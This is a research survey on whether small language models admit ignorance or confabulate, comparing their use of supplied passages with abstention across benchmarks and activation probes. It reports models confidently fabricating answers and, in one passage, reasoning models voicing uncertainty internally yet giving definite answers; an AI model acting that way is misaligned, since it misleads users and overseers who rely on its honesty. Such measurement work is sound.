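Models that are allowed to abstain may still answer. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) gave three leading models linguistic puzzles in which the solver works out an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. They deleted one example from each puzzle and told the models to write "N/A" wherever the remaining examples were insufficient. GPT-5.4 abstained on two of the 106 altered puzzles. Both were versions of one puzzle on which it had also abstained before the deletion.

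### Scoring the replies

Kim and colleagues score an answer as correct if the reference string appears in the reply, and detect abstention from a list of set phrases. String matching is repeatable and takes little compute, but "the capital of Peru" would fail to match "Lima", and "the passage mentions only her maps" might not match any phrase on the abstention list. A judge model can handle both, although its instructions then determine the score. Kirichenko and colleagues' definition of abstention includes expressions of uncertainty and caveats, so it would cover a reply such as "She was probably born in Bergen, but I can't be sure." *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) instructs its judge to treat a hedged best guess like this as an answer. This stricter rule is safer for measuring confabulation, since the model has still named a town without any basis.

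Judges also make mistakes. Kirichenko and colleagues' judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time, and Thakur and colleagues' judge did so 96% of the time. Suppose that a model abstains on 10% of unknown items and that the judge is equally likely to err in either direction. A judge with 88% accuracy would report about 20%:

0.10 × 0.88 + 0.90 × 0.12 ≈ 0.20

At 96% accuracy, the reported figure would be 13%. A real judge's errors may not be symmetrical, but a judge that performs well on average can still double the apparent abstention rate of a model that rarely abstains.

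### Certifying the passage

A low context-use score means little if the passage never contained the answer. *Divide-Then-Align* checks whether the correct answer appears in the top three retrieved passages, and Kim and colleagues certify a passage as uninformative if the answer string is absent. But if the question is where Oskeld was born and the answer is Lima, a passage can mention Lima without saying she was born there, or give her birthplace only as "the capital of Peru".

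Thakur and colleagues used a separate model to check whether ten retrieved passages for each question supported the answer, and they reviewed the unanswerable questions by hand. Even so, the standard retriever found the target passage for only 91.0% of the answerable questions. For the rest, the retriever's failure to find the passage could be mistaken for the tested model's failure to read it.

Muhamed and colleagues accepted an altered item only if every verifying model approved it, because verifiers sometimes agreed barely more often than chance would predict and many rated their own items too generously. A human expert then approved 93.1% of a sample from one benchmark and 88.3% of a sample from the other, so some faulty items probably remain.

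Majmudar and Filatova's deletions offer tighter control because each altered puzzle differs from the original by one example. They delete the example whose removal leaves the most questions without a needed word. This test is approximate because it treats any string between spaces as a word, and because a solver might rebuild a missing form from stems and endings elsewhere in the puzzle. It is easier to be certain that the answer is missing when the passage is about an invented cartographer. The experimenter writes a passage with one sentence about Oskeld's birth, then deletes only that sentence to make the insufficient version.

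### When memory passes for reading

van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, shows how much memory can contribute to an apparent test of reading. He took 400 paragraphs from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, with one question for each. He asked GPT-4o mini every question ten times with the full paragraph and ten times without it, and required answers of one to three words. The items fell into four groups.

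| Group | With the paragraph | Without it | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | Always right | Always right | 54 |
| Biased | Always right | The same wrong answer each time | 41 |
| Uncertain | Always right | Answers vary | 175 |
| Other | Mostly items the model sometimes got wrong | Mixed | 130 |

Without the paragraph, the model correctly answered that the Denver Broncos represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50, so it had memorised that fact. When asked what "AFC" stood for, it answered "American Football Conference" with the paragraph, but repeatedly named an Asian football body without it. When asked for the game's theme without the paragraph, it made up various answers instead of "golden anniversary".

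The model was always right on 270 items when it had the paragraph, but it had memorised the answers to 54 of them, or a fifth. If an experimenter destroyed its ability to use the paragraph, it could still answer those 54, and a score that didn't separate memorised items from the rest would make it look as if a fifth of its context use had survived. Conversely, damage to stored knowledge could lower that score even if the model's ability to use the paragraph remained intact.

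Biased items complicate tests of abstention. Under Kim and colleagues' rule they count as unknown, since none of the ten unaided answers is right. But a model with a stable false belief about "AFC" differs from one that has never encountered any mention of Maren Oskeld, and its failure to abstain needs a different explanation. Van Buuren's short-answer format did not allow abstention, so his groups show where a model lacks the answer but not whether it would have admitted this.

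### An example with 100 entities

Once the sort is complete, researchers can compare the two capacities item by item. Suppose a small model reads the birthplace correctly from a passage for 85 of 100 unfamiliar entities. Without a passage, it abstains on 10 and confabulates about the other 90, and 8 of the 10 abstentions fall among the 85 entities whose birthplaces it read correctly.

| | Abstains without a passage | Confabulates without a passage | Total |
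|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the passage correctly | 8 | 77 | 85 |
| Misreads the passage | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The model abstains on 9% of the items it reads well (8 of 85) and 13% of the rest (2 of 15). If abstaining were unrelated to reading well, about 8.5 of the 10 abstentions would fall among the 85, very close to the observed 8. Fisher's exact test gives a probability of 0.64 that chance alone would produce a split at least this unusual.

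This result does not show that the capacities are unrelated. The 95% confidence interval for the group of 15 runs from roughly 4% to 38%, which allows for a large difference in either direction. The test also had too few abstentions and misreadings to detect a tendency for success on one task to accompany success on the other. Even if all 10 abstentions had fallen among the 85, chance alone would produce that result 18% of the time. If the difference between 9% and 13% were real, an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 4,400 entities.

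Majmudar and Filatova used McNemar's test, a paired test that counts only the items where two outcomes differ. Applied to this table, it would compare the 77 entities on which the model succeeds only at reading with the 2 on which it succeeds only at abstaining. That imbalance would be a single dissociation, which leaves open whether the two capacities share anything. The test is more useful for comparing the same items before and after a lesion.

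Researchers can get more information from 100 entities by replacing each yes-or-no outcome with a graded one, such as the share of ten replies in which the model abstains or the score difference Δ between answering and abstaining. The 77 entities that the model reads well but confabulates about are a good test set for interventions, because an increase in abstention on them would be easy to see.

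### A missing habit or a missing signal

As the threshold example showed, a model that makes up facts about 90% of unfamiliar entities may still have a clear familiarity signal. It may only lack the training to say "I don't know" when that signal indicates an unfamiliar entity.

Some behaviour suggests that models have information about which questions to decline but lack the habit of acting on it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning but still gave a definite final answer, though they caution that such reasoning can be deceptive. They also found that a system prompt describing when to abstain raised abstention without much loss of precision, which is hard to explain if models had no such information. Kim and colleagues, however, concluded from the 43.3% false abstention rate that models rely on whether the passage looks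 useful because they cannot reliably judge what they know.

The most direct extra measure is to ask the model in a separate conversation whether the entity exists, with a question such as "Was there a cartographer called Maren Oskeld?" The question should be asked about both invented and well-known names, since some models tend to answer yes. A model that rejects the invented names and accepts the known ones, but still makes up birthplaces for the invented people, has information that it isn't using. For a real but obscure person, "yes" is the correct answer, so it is better to ask, "Do you know anything about this person?"

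Majmudar and Filatova found a similar gap with their puzzles. When asked to judge whether altered puzzles were still solvable, Gemini 3 Flash correctly rejected 33 of the 46 that had lost a needed word. When asked to solve puzzles altered in the same way, it abstained on only 4 of 53. But as a judge it also had the original puzzle and the answer key, so it may have detected the loss by comparing the altered puzzle with them, which it couldn't do as a solver.

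Stated confidence is another candidate. Muhamed and colleagues asked models how confident they were and found that more than 73% of responses gave the maximum confidence, although accuracy was only 40–69%. Poorly calibrated confidence can still distinguish known from unknown items. A model that always claimed 99% confidence about Curie and 95% about Oskeld would be badly calibrated about Oskeld but would separate the two perfectly. Researchers should therefore also calculate the AUROC of stated confidence between known and unknown items. When most responses give the maximum, ties will keep the AUROC low whatever the model represents internally.

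Sampling several answers avoids relying on what the model claims about itself. van Buuren measured how varied the answers were by their entropy,

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of samples giving answer k. If a model says "Bergen" five times and "Oslo" five times, H is 0.69. If it says "Bergen" five times and names five other towns once each, H is 1.50. The most common answer has a share of 50% in both cases, so that share alone misses the difference. When van Buuren kept only half of each paragraph, entropy explained 24% of the variation in accuracy, and the share of the most common answer explained 19%.

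Varied answers show that the model has no settled answer, but not that some component detects the lack of one. Sampling also misses the 41 biased items, where the model gave the same wrong answer every time and H was zero. Even if all three measures fail to separate known from unknown entities, the model could still have a familiarity signal that doesn't affect what it writes and can be found only in its activations.

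## What behavioural tests of small models have found

Test results vary widely on whether small models can use a passage. In one test, a seven-billion-parameter model fails on most questions even though the passage contains the answer. In another, a four-billion-parameter model reads nearly nine in ten facts correctly. This matters because if a model cannot use a passage, researchers cannot compare how it uses context with how it abstains.

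### Can small models use a passage?

Sanchit Pandey's *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* reports the most pessimistic result. It tested five models with 360 million to eight billion parameters. Each model first answered the questions without a passage, and Pandey counted those it got right as known. The four smaller models then received an "oracle" passage that contained the reference answer for each of 756 questions. On questions it had failed without a passage, Qwen2.5-7B gave the exact reference answer 14.6% of the time, compared with 12.8% for the three-billion-parameter model, 10.0% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and zero for the smallest. Counting wordy and partial answers as correct raises Qwen2.5-7B's score to about 21%. Refusals made up 24% of its failures.

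These scores may reflect the passages more than the models. Pandey's software chose each passage because it contained the answer string, and it searched only about 2% of English Wikipedia. A random 2% sample would include the article a question was based on about one time in fifty. Other articles can state the same fact, but the software found a match for three-quarters of the questions, which suggests that many passages mentioned the answer in an unrelated context. The better of the two basic retrieval systems also placed a passage containing the answer string among its top 20 results for only 22.9% of questions, which would be surprising if most of the matching passages were about the question.

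Pandey acknowledges that some oracle passages may mention the answer only incidentally, and reports that dropping the lowest-scoring 15% changed the results by at most one percentage point. That check would not help much if most passages had the same fault.

Some of the refusals may therefore have been correct. In one example, the model replied that the context did not show who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*. The prompt asked for an answer based on the context, so this reply was right if the passage mentioned Andrew Lloyd Webber only as, say, the owner of a theatre. In the 1.5- and three-billion-parameter models, oracle passages disrupted known answers about as much as ordinary search results did. Pandey attributes this to the mere presence of text, but unhelpful passages could also explain it.

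Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, used questions from the same two datasets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, but with the datasets' own evidence passages. The models were Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the last of which Pandey also tested. When the instructions did not mention abstention, the models answered 91.7% of the questions, and 56.9% of those answers matched the reference exactly.

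Memory accounts for little of this. On a subset of 532 questions, the models' accuracy without a passage was 12.0% overall, while each model reached at least 53.3% with one. Suppose that every question a model got right from memory stayed right when it had the passage. Its accuracy on the remaining questions would then be at least

(0.533 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12) ≈ 0.47

which is roughly three times Pandey's figure. The comparison flatters the models a little, because these 532 questions were easier than the rest and because each Natural Questions prompt repeated its one evidence passage five times. The repetition probably didn't matter much, though. When Setiawan replaced two of the five passages with irrelevant ones, exact matches among the answers fell only to 54.9%. Setiawan also checked 200 of these mixed sets of passages by hand and rated 96% of them sufficient or borderline.

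*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) tests models on invented facts. Its benchmark, RIKER, fills a database with made-up leases, sales reports and staff evaluations, then uses templates to turn the records into documents. A typical question asks for the monthly rent in a particular lease. No model can have learned the answer in training, so a correct reply has to come from the documents.

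Roig's larger follow-up, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, found that a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered 88% of such questions correctly from about 32,000 tokens of documents. Accuracy did fall with model size in the Llama family, from 67% at eight billion parameters to 51% at three billion and 15% at one billion. Pandey's conclusion may hold for the smallest models, but it is too strong for models with four to eight billion parameters.

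RIKER also shows that small models can read facts about entities they did not encounter in training, but not whether they read facts about familiar entities better. Pandey's results don't answer that question either. With an oracle passage, the seven-billion-parameter model scored 58.4% on known questions and 14.6% on unknown ones. But it had already answered every known question correctly without the passage, so the 58.4% shows how often it still recalled the answer when the passage interfered. A fair test would give familiar and unfamiliar entities the same kind of new fact, such as an invented address for Marie Curie and another for Maren Oskeld, and compare how often the model reports each one.

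### Reading and fabrication in the same model

RIKER measures each model's reading and fabrication on the same documents. Some questions can be answered from the documents. Others are about people and companies that appear nowhere in them, or about details that a document leaves out, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The correct reply to these is "Unknown" or "N/A", and any specific answer counts as a fabrication.

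The first RIKER study is too small to tell us much about fabrication at this document length. Only about 11 of its 110 questions tested for it, so although each model answered them eight times, a single question still accounted for about nine percentage points of a model's fabrication rate. Llama 3.1 8B fabricated 62.5% of the time in that study and 40% in the follow-up, which used more questions. The follow-up's results for its nine models under ten billion parameters are below, each at the sampling setting with the best overall accuracy for that model.

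| Model | Facts read correctly | Absent facts fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (2507 release) | 88% | 26% |
| Qwen3 8B | 82% | 27% |
| Qwen3 4B (original release) | 80% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 68% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 40% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51% | 42% |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 47% | 79% |
| Granite 4.0 H Micro | 46% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15% | 47% |

The two releases of Qwen3 4B are the most informative pair because they are the same size and from the same family. The later release scored eight points higher on reading but fabricated less than half as often. Something in its training seems to have affected fabrication far more than reading. The first RIKER study found the same pattern in these two models. The later release scored ten points higher on reading, and its fabrication rate was 19 points lower.

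Roig concludes in a follow-up that reading and resistance to fabrication are distinct capabilities that are only weakly correlated. He argues partly that if they were the same ability, a model that reads 90% of facts correctly should fabricate about 10% of the time. But there is no reason to expect the two rates to add up to 100%, because the questions differ in difficulty and a model's threshold for answering affects the rates differently.

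The published scores also suggest a stronger relationship than "weak". Across all 35 models, they give a correlation of about −0.69 between reading and fabrication, so models that read better tend to fabricate less. For the nine small models, the correlation is −0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.86 to 0.31, which is compatible with a strong relationship or with none. Even the stronger correlation is not evidence of a shared mechanism, because better training in general could improve both scores.

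There are large exceptions to the trend, and a model that reads well can still fabricate often. Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air, both much larger than the models in the table, read about equally well (90% and 91%), but at their best settings Llama fabricated 50% of the time and GLM 3%.

RIKER's absent entities test only one of the two kinds of ignorance. A model can discover that a company is missing from the documents by searching them and finding no match. It doesn't need a signal that the company is missing from its weights, and such a signal wouldn't help much, because the companies that do appear in the documents are just as unfamiliar. RIKER's fabrication score is therefore closer to a measure of the sufficiency signal than of the familiarity signal, and it can't show how the same models would respond to a question about Maren Oskeld with no documents.

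### The same question with different passages

Setiawan asked each question under several conditions, changing only the supplied text. All five passages were evidence passages in the supportive condition, and three were in the degraded condition. In the missing condition, all five were passages that a search system had ranked highly but that did not contain the answer. The misleading condition used four such passages and one evidence passage in which software had replaced the answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another singer's name. The models also answered with no passages.

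Setiawan compared five policies for getting the models to abstain. The first three are prompts: one that does not mention abstention, one that tells the model to abstain if the context is insufficient, and one that asks it to reason about sufficiency first. The other two use the second prompt and add a check against the model's answer from memory. One abstains if the two answers differ, and the other abstains if a separate model judges that at least one passage contradicts the answer from memory.

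| Policy | Answers with supportive passages | Answers with a misleading passage |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstention | 91.7% | 58.2% |
| Permission to abstain | 79.3% | 41.6% |
| Reasoning about sufficiency | 78.5% | 37.8% |
| Comparison of the two answers | 33.4% | 13.3% |
| Check for contradiction | 54.7% | 14.0% |

When the supplied text lacked the answer and the models had permission to abstain, none answered more than 1% of the questions on either dataset. Without that permission, the rate stayed below 4%, except for Phi-4-mini on Natural Questions, which answered 26.7%. By contrast, the fabrication rates in the RIKER table are 26–79%, even though both tests leave the answer out of the supplied text. Llama 3.1 8B, which was included in both tests, fabricated 40% of the time in RIKER and less than 1% of the time in this one.

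Several differences between the tests could account for this. Setiawan's prompts contained at most 1,500 tokens of passages, while RIKER's contained about 32,000, with many similar leases and people that a model could confuse. Setiawan also required every reply to begin with a choice between "answer" and "abstain", so abstaining was an option even when the prompt didn't otherwise mention it. Neither study varied these features separately, so it isn't clear which matters most. A fabrication rate near zero on one such test is weak evidence that a model will abstain on another.

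Permission to abstain seems mainly to have made the models more cautious, and only slightly better at choosing which questions to answer. When allowed to abstain, the models withdrew 378 answers to questions with supportive passages, and 45.8% of those answers had been correct. If they had withdrawn answers at random, about 57% would have been correct, since that was the overall accuracy of their answers.

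The reasoning prompt added little, and Setiawan concludes that reasoning about sufficiency does not help models detect misleading passages. But the required format made models decide whether to answer or abstain before writing any reasoning, so the result doesn't show what would happen if they reasoned first.

Setiawan treats every answer to a misleading passage as a failure to abstain, but many of these answers are successful uses of context, because the model reports the answer that the edited passage supports. With permission to abstain, 63% of the answers in this condition repeated the planted name or date. The models followed the text, which contained no sign that it was wrong. They failed to compare the passage with what they knew, and on most of these questions they knew too little to do so.

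When allowed to abstain, Llama 3.1 8B answered 74.3% of misleading questions from Natural Questions but only 27.9% of those from HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that the swap may disturb the chain of reasoning that HotpotQA questions require. A simpler possibility is that the model often abstained because it had too little text to answer from. HotpotQA questions depend on two evidence passages, and the misleading condition included only one, in edited form, so many of these questions may have been unanswerable even if the model trusted the edited passage.

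### What the same models do without the passage

Setiawan's comparison policy also provides evidence on the pattern that prompted this inquiry, in which a model reads well but confabulates. The policy replaces a model's answer with an abstention only if the model, asked the same question without passages, gives a different answer and rates its confidence at 50 or more out of 100. Setiawan reports the abstention rate for questions that the model had answered correctly from supportive passages. This is the rate at which a model read the right answer in the passages but confidently gave a different one without them.

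That rate was 63.2% for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions. It averages about 68% over both datasets and the two larger models, Llama and Qwen. The models had been prompted to abstain if they did not know the answer.

These figures somewhat overstate confabulation because the comparison measures word overlap, so "Einstein" would count as different from "Albert Einstein". The contradiction check is less sensitive to wording, and it overrode 30.5% of Llama's correctly read answers on Natural Questions. The true rate of confident wrong answers may lie between the two figures. Even at the lower rate, for three in ten questions that the model answered correctly with the passage, it would have made up an answer or relied on a false belief without it.

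Phi-4-mini, a smaller model, admitted ignorance far more often than the other two. Without passages, it abstained on 95% of the HotpotQA questions, and the comparison policy overrode only 4.5% of the answers it had read correctly. Even with supportive passages, it answered only 56% of Natural Questions items when allowed to abstain, compared with 89% for Llama. A higher threshold for answering would produce both differences, so Phi's abstentions do not show that it detects its own ignorance any better than the other models do.

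Llama and Qwen almost always abstained when the passages lacked the answer, but often answered confidently when given no passages. The instructions contributed to this difference, since the prompt with passages restricted the models to the supplied text, while the prompt without passages asked them to use their own knowledge. But the difference also fits the *DeclineCraft* finding that adding unhelpful passages increased abstention. Models may detect a mismatch between a text and a question more easily than the absence of an answer in their own weights.

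### Invented concepts

*PhantomBench* tests whether models abstain when they are given no passage. Haeji Jung and Hila Gonen recombined parts of real names to produce more than 60,000 concepts, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Battle for Wagner", and kept only those that never appeared in over two trillion tokens of web pages, books and papers. They asked 21 models whether each concept existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated. Another model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and any other reply counted as a hallucination.

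The full test covered six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They hallucinated on 16.2% of questions about whether a concept existed and 33.4% of questions about what it meant. When the terms were invented, Gemma 2 9B, for instance, failed on 7% of existence questions and 28% of meaning questions. Jung and Gonen suggest that models are more likely to make things up when a question presupposes that its subject is real. If so, the models have some information about which concepts are invented but often fail to use it when asked for a definition.

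Presupposition cannot be the whole explanation, because questions about dates presuppose existence too. Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated on less than 1% of date questions about invented terms, but on 14% of existence questions and 26% of meaning questions. A model can often work out a plausible meaning from the parts of a name. Levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so "skin inflammation caused by levamisole" is a sensible guess, whether or not anyone has used the phrase. The parts of a name offer no similar clue to a date. Part of the gap between existence and meaning questions may reflect reasonable inference, which the benchmark counts as hallucination.

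The gap in failure rates between existence and meaning questions also varied by model and concept. For invented events, works and places, Llama 3.1 8B failed almost equally often on existence questions (7.4%) and meaning questions (7.9%), while Mistral 7B failed on 17% of existence questions and 48% of meaning questions.

Some small models rarely hallucinated. Llama 3.1 8B did so on 7.3% of questions overall and Qwen2.5-7B on 9.1%, compared with 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Larger models did not always hallucinate less. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model hallucinated more often than the 8-billion-parameter one on nearly every type of question. In the Qwen3 family, hallucination about the meaning of invented entities fell from 31% at 1.7 billion parameters to 10% at 14 billion, then rose to 24% at 32 billion.

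Further medical training had mixed effects. MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, hallucinated about invented medical terms 47% of the time, compared with 90% for the general model. A medical version of Mistral 7B did worse than the original.

The models that abstained most on invented concepts, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3 8B, also tended to abstain more on common real ones. Jung and Gonen infer that part of these models' success comes from a general tendency to abstain, as with Phi-4-mini. Some of the abstentions on real concepts were probably justified, because the benchmark used the same kinds of question for every concept, and a question about where a scientific term "took place" may have no answer. Jung and Gonen found that when models abstained on common concepts, they often acknowledged that the concept existed and declined only to give the requested detail. Most of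 the models still abstained much more on invented concepts than on common ones.

An abstention can contain made-up facts. Jung and Gonen examined 64 abstentions by hand and found false or invented claims in 17% of them, typically about related concepts. For example, a model might correctly abstain when asked about a Battle for Wagner, then describe another battle that never happened. Scoring each reply only as an abstention or a hallucination misses false claims within abstentions.

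### One model across the tests

Llama 3.1 8B took part in the main tests of abstention, and its results show how much the measured rate depends on the test.

| What the model lacked | Unsupported answers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Any knowledge of an invented concept, with no passage | 7% | *PhantomBench* |
| The answer to a real question, with five unhelpful passages and permission to abstain | 0–1% | Setiawan |
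| An entity or detail, in about 32,000 tokens of documents | 40% | Roig's follow-up |
| The passage from which it had read the correct answer, with permission to abstain | 31–63% | Setiawan, Natural Questions only |

The studies define and score errors differently, so small differences between rows would mean little. But the first and last rows differ greatly, and in both cases the model had no passage. The questions in the last row were real and often concerned familiar subjects, so the model may have recognised the subject without knowing the particular fact, whereas it could not have recognised an invented concept. A familiarity signal that responds to names would help with the invented concept but could mislead the model on the real question by indicating a known entity and encouraging an answer.

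This also limits what we can conclude from *PhantomBench* about rare real concepts. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and concept type, abstention on invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with abstention on rare real ones, but at only 0.322 with abstention on common ones. The rare concepts appeared at most 15 times in the collection, so the models had probably learned little about them. These findings may not apply to questions about an unknown detail of a well-known subject.

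### Which capacity fails without the other

These tests provide good evidence that a model can use supplied context yet fail to admit ignorance. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B can find an answer in a passage, then confidently give a different answer to the same question when the passage is removed. Setiawan compared the two behaviours within each model, so differences in training cannot explain the result. However, the tests show a dissociation in only one direction, and a low threshold for answering could produce it.

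None of these studies reports the opposite pattern, in which a small model abstains on unfamiliar entities and answers questions about familiar ones but cannot take an answer from a passage that clearly states it. Phi-4-mini abstains readily but can also answer from passages, and the models that abstained most in *PhantomBench* include the two that did this well in Setiawan's tests. Pandey found that SmolLM2-360M could not use passages at all, but it mostly produced incoherent text, so its failures were not specific to using passages.

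Two models in the RIKER table come closest to a double dissociation, with each doing better than the other at one task. Granite 4.0 H Tiny read 47% of facts correctly but avoided fabrication on only 21% of the absent ones, while Llama 3.2 1B read 15% correctly and avoided fabrication on 53%. But a model that often replied "Unknown" regardless of the question would also read few facts correctly and fabricate less, and RIKER's published scores do not separate wrong answers from mistaken abstentions. Llama 3.2 1B would be an example of the missing pattern only if it replied "Unknown" much more often when the fact was absent than when it was present.

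## What probes find inside models that lack an answer

A model that makes up a birthplace for Maren Oskeld may still process her name differently from Marie Curie's. Researchers record the model's activations before it begins to answer, then test whether a probe or some simpler measure can tell unfamiliar names from familiar ones. They can also compare activations for passages that contain an answer with those for passages that lack it. Small models carry signals for both name familiarity and whether a passage contains the answer, but it is much less clear whether these are the same signal.

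### Familiar and unfamiliar names

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* reports the most detailed measurements of the familiarity signal in small models. Grzegorz Brzezinka tested four Polish language models from the Bielik family, with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. The questions covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure names and 42 invented names that looked Polish in each category. A typical prompt asked, in Polish, "Who is Robert Lewandowski? Answer in one sentence."

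Brzezinka measured how widely activity spread across the neurons of an MLP layer at the last token of the prompt. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, its share of the activity is

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ²

The inverse participation ratio, Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is each neuron's share of the activity, is high when a few neurons account for most of it. The ratio is 1 if one neuron accounts for all the activity and 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 if four neurons contribute equally. The other measure is the entropy of the shares, which is high when activity is spread out. The hypothesis was that activity would be concentrated when the model recalled a familiar entity and spread out when the entity was unfamiliar. Neither measure requires training on labelled examples.

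The better of the two measures separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 for every category and model size. A probe trained on labelled examples scored 0.99 to 1.00. The results for athletes also include how well the models answered.

| Model size | Dispersion, famous v. invented | Dispersion, famous v. obscure | Famous athletes answered fully correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
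| 1.5 billion | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.98 | 0.99 | 2 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.96 | 1.00 | 10 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.97 | 0.97 | 19 of 42 |

### Luck, name length and wording

An AUROC of 0.5 is too low a baseline for these scores because each is the best across all layers and both measures. In the 60-layer model, that means the best of 120 scores, which would usually beat 0.5 by luck even if none were informative. To find out by how much, Brzezinka shuffled the "famous" and "invented" labels among the names and repeated the whole analysis, including the choice of layer and measure, 10,000 times per model. The best score averaged about 0.65, and only 5% of shuffles scored above roughly 0.71, a threshold called the permutation floor. The floor for the trained probe was 0.72 to 0.74. No shuffle matched the real scores. Brzezinka also chose the layer and measure on half the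 names and tested them on the other half, where dispersion still averaged an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.97.

A similar floor should also apply to the earlier comparison between obscure and invented athletes, which used the same number of names. Dispersion scored 0.70 to 0.82 on that comparison, and the smallest model's 0.70 is no better than luck. But a trained probe scored at least 0.82 in every model, so the activations contain something about invented names besides their unfamiliarity, though dispersion detects it clearly only in the two larger models.

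Name length is a possible confound because an invented name may split into more tokens than a famous one. For athletes, token count alone separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.68 in the two smaller models and 0.61 in the two larger ones. For writers and musicians, token count did no better than chance, but dispersion scored 0.95 to 0.98. The comparison between famous and obscure athletes uses no invented names, and dispersion did at least as well there.

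The wording of the question had a larger effect. Probes trained on one category and tested on another had average scores of 0.92 to 0.99 in the four models, but some transfers failed badly. In the seven-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on cities scored only 0.64 on athletes. The prompts for cities had asked "What is...?" where the others asked "Who is...?", so Brzezinka tried asking "What do you know about...?" for both cities and writers. With the same wording, probes trained on writers scored at least 0.999 on cities in every model, but probes trained on cities still scored only about 0.82 on writers in the two larger models. When a probe fails on a new kind of prompt, the wording may therefore be the cause.

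Brzezinka capped the largest 1% of activations so that a few extreme neurons wouldn't dominate. This choice favoured the result, since it was the best of four settings tried on the smallest model. With the other three, the best entropy score was 0.89 to 0.91 instead of 0.94, still far above the floor.

### What the Bielik models wrote

The smallest Bielik model separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly but gave fully correct answers about none of them. To count as fully correct, all five sampled answers about an athlete had to be accepted by a judge model. The judge could also fail an answer because the 64-token limit had cut it off, so Brzezinka rescored the answers with a more lenient rubric. With the new rubric, the counts rose to 6, 16, 24 and 33 of 42, from the smallest model to the largest. Accuracy improved steeply with size on both rubrics.

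The familiarity signal hardly changed with model size, but telling a national sports star from an invented person is easy. A harder comparison might show that familiarity also improves with size. The results show that a model can recognise a name long before it can reliably state facts about the person. For example, a Bielik model might recognise Lewandowski but wrongly say that he won a world championship.

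Brzezinka also tested whether the activations could separate correct answers from false ones among the famous athletes alone. In the tests with at least eight athletes in each group, probe scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.93, with no consistent pattern across models. Dispersion scored 0.68 to 0.78 in the same tests, much lower than on familiarity. This fits the results for Llama 3.1 8B in the previous section, which suggested that a familiarity signal is a poor predictor of errors when the model knows the subject but not the requested fact.

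The study also used semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of the answer varies between samples. It separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.83, but scored up to 0.87 at separating correct from incorrect answers. Brzezinka concludes that semantic entropy succeeds where dispersion fails, but the two results come from different sets of athletes. The 0.87 comes from all 126 athletes, including 84 obscure or invented ones about whom the models had almost nothing correct to report, so any good measure of familiarity would do well. The dispersion result comes from the harder task of finding errors among the 42 famous athletes.

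The models almost never admitted ignorance, although two-thirds of their 2,520 answers about athletes concerned obscure or invented people. Two answers were refusals, both from the 11-billion-parameter model, and one was a hedge. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged abstention. But when Brzezinka gave the same prompts to two of Google's Gemma 4 models, the 12-billion-parameter model declined all five times for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and 7 of the famous ones. The smaller model, E4B, did not decline all five times for any athlete.

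The probe's average AUROC for distinguishing famous from obscure names was 0.94 in both Gemma models. As in the earlier example with a single threshold, models with similar information can abstain at very different rates. The comparison is approximate because the 0.94 is an average over all four categories, while the abstention figures are for athletes only. Even so, a lack of information about familiarity is unlikely to explain why the smaller model never abstained.

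### Passages that lack the answer

Evidence for a sufficiency signal goes back to *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which tested three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a question and a passage, and some passages lacked the answer. Without a hint that a question might be unanswerable, the models usually answered anyway. On Natural Questions, the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 detected unanswerable questions with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 5.7 out of 100 without a hint and 85.6 with one.

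Slobodkin and colleagues then trained linear probes on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions, using activations from the model's last layer as it produced the first token of its reply. The probes could detect that a question was unanswerable even when the model answered it. In the 20-billion-parameter Flan-UL2, the activations formed three fairly distinct groups: answerable questions, unanswerable questions the model declined to answer, and unanswerable questions it answered. But the last layer feeds directly into the scores for the next token, so the probe may have detected a leaning towards "unanswerable" too weak to determine the reply. Slobodkin and colleagues also found that when the model kept several candidate replies, one of them was often an abstention, even when a made-up answer ranked first.

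They reported that probes trained on one dataset worked on the others. Lavi, Milo and Geva had less success with this kind of probe in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, which tested Llama-3-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. On new datasets, the probe caught 30.2% fewer unanswerable questions on average. A probe can use any pattern in its training data, including patterns that don't occur in other datasets.

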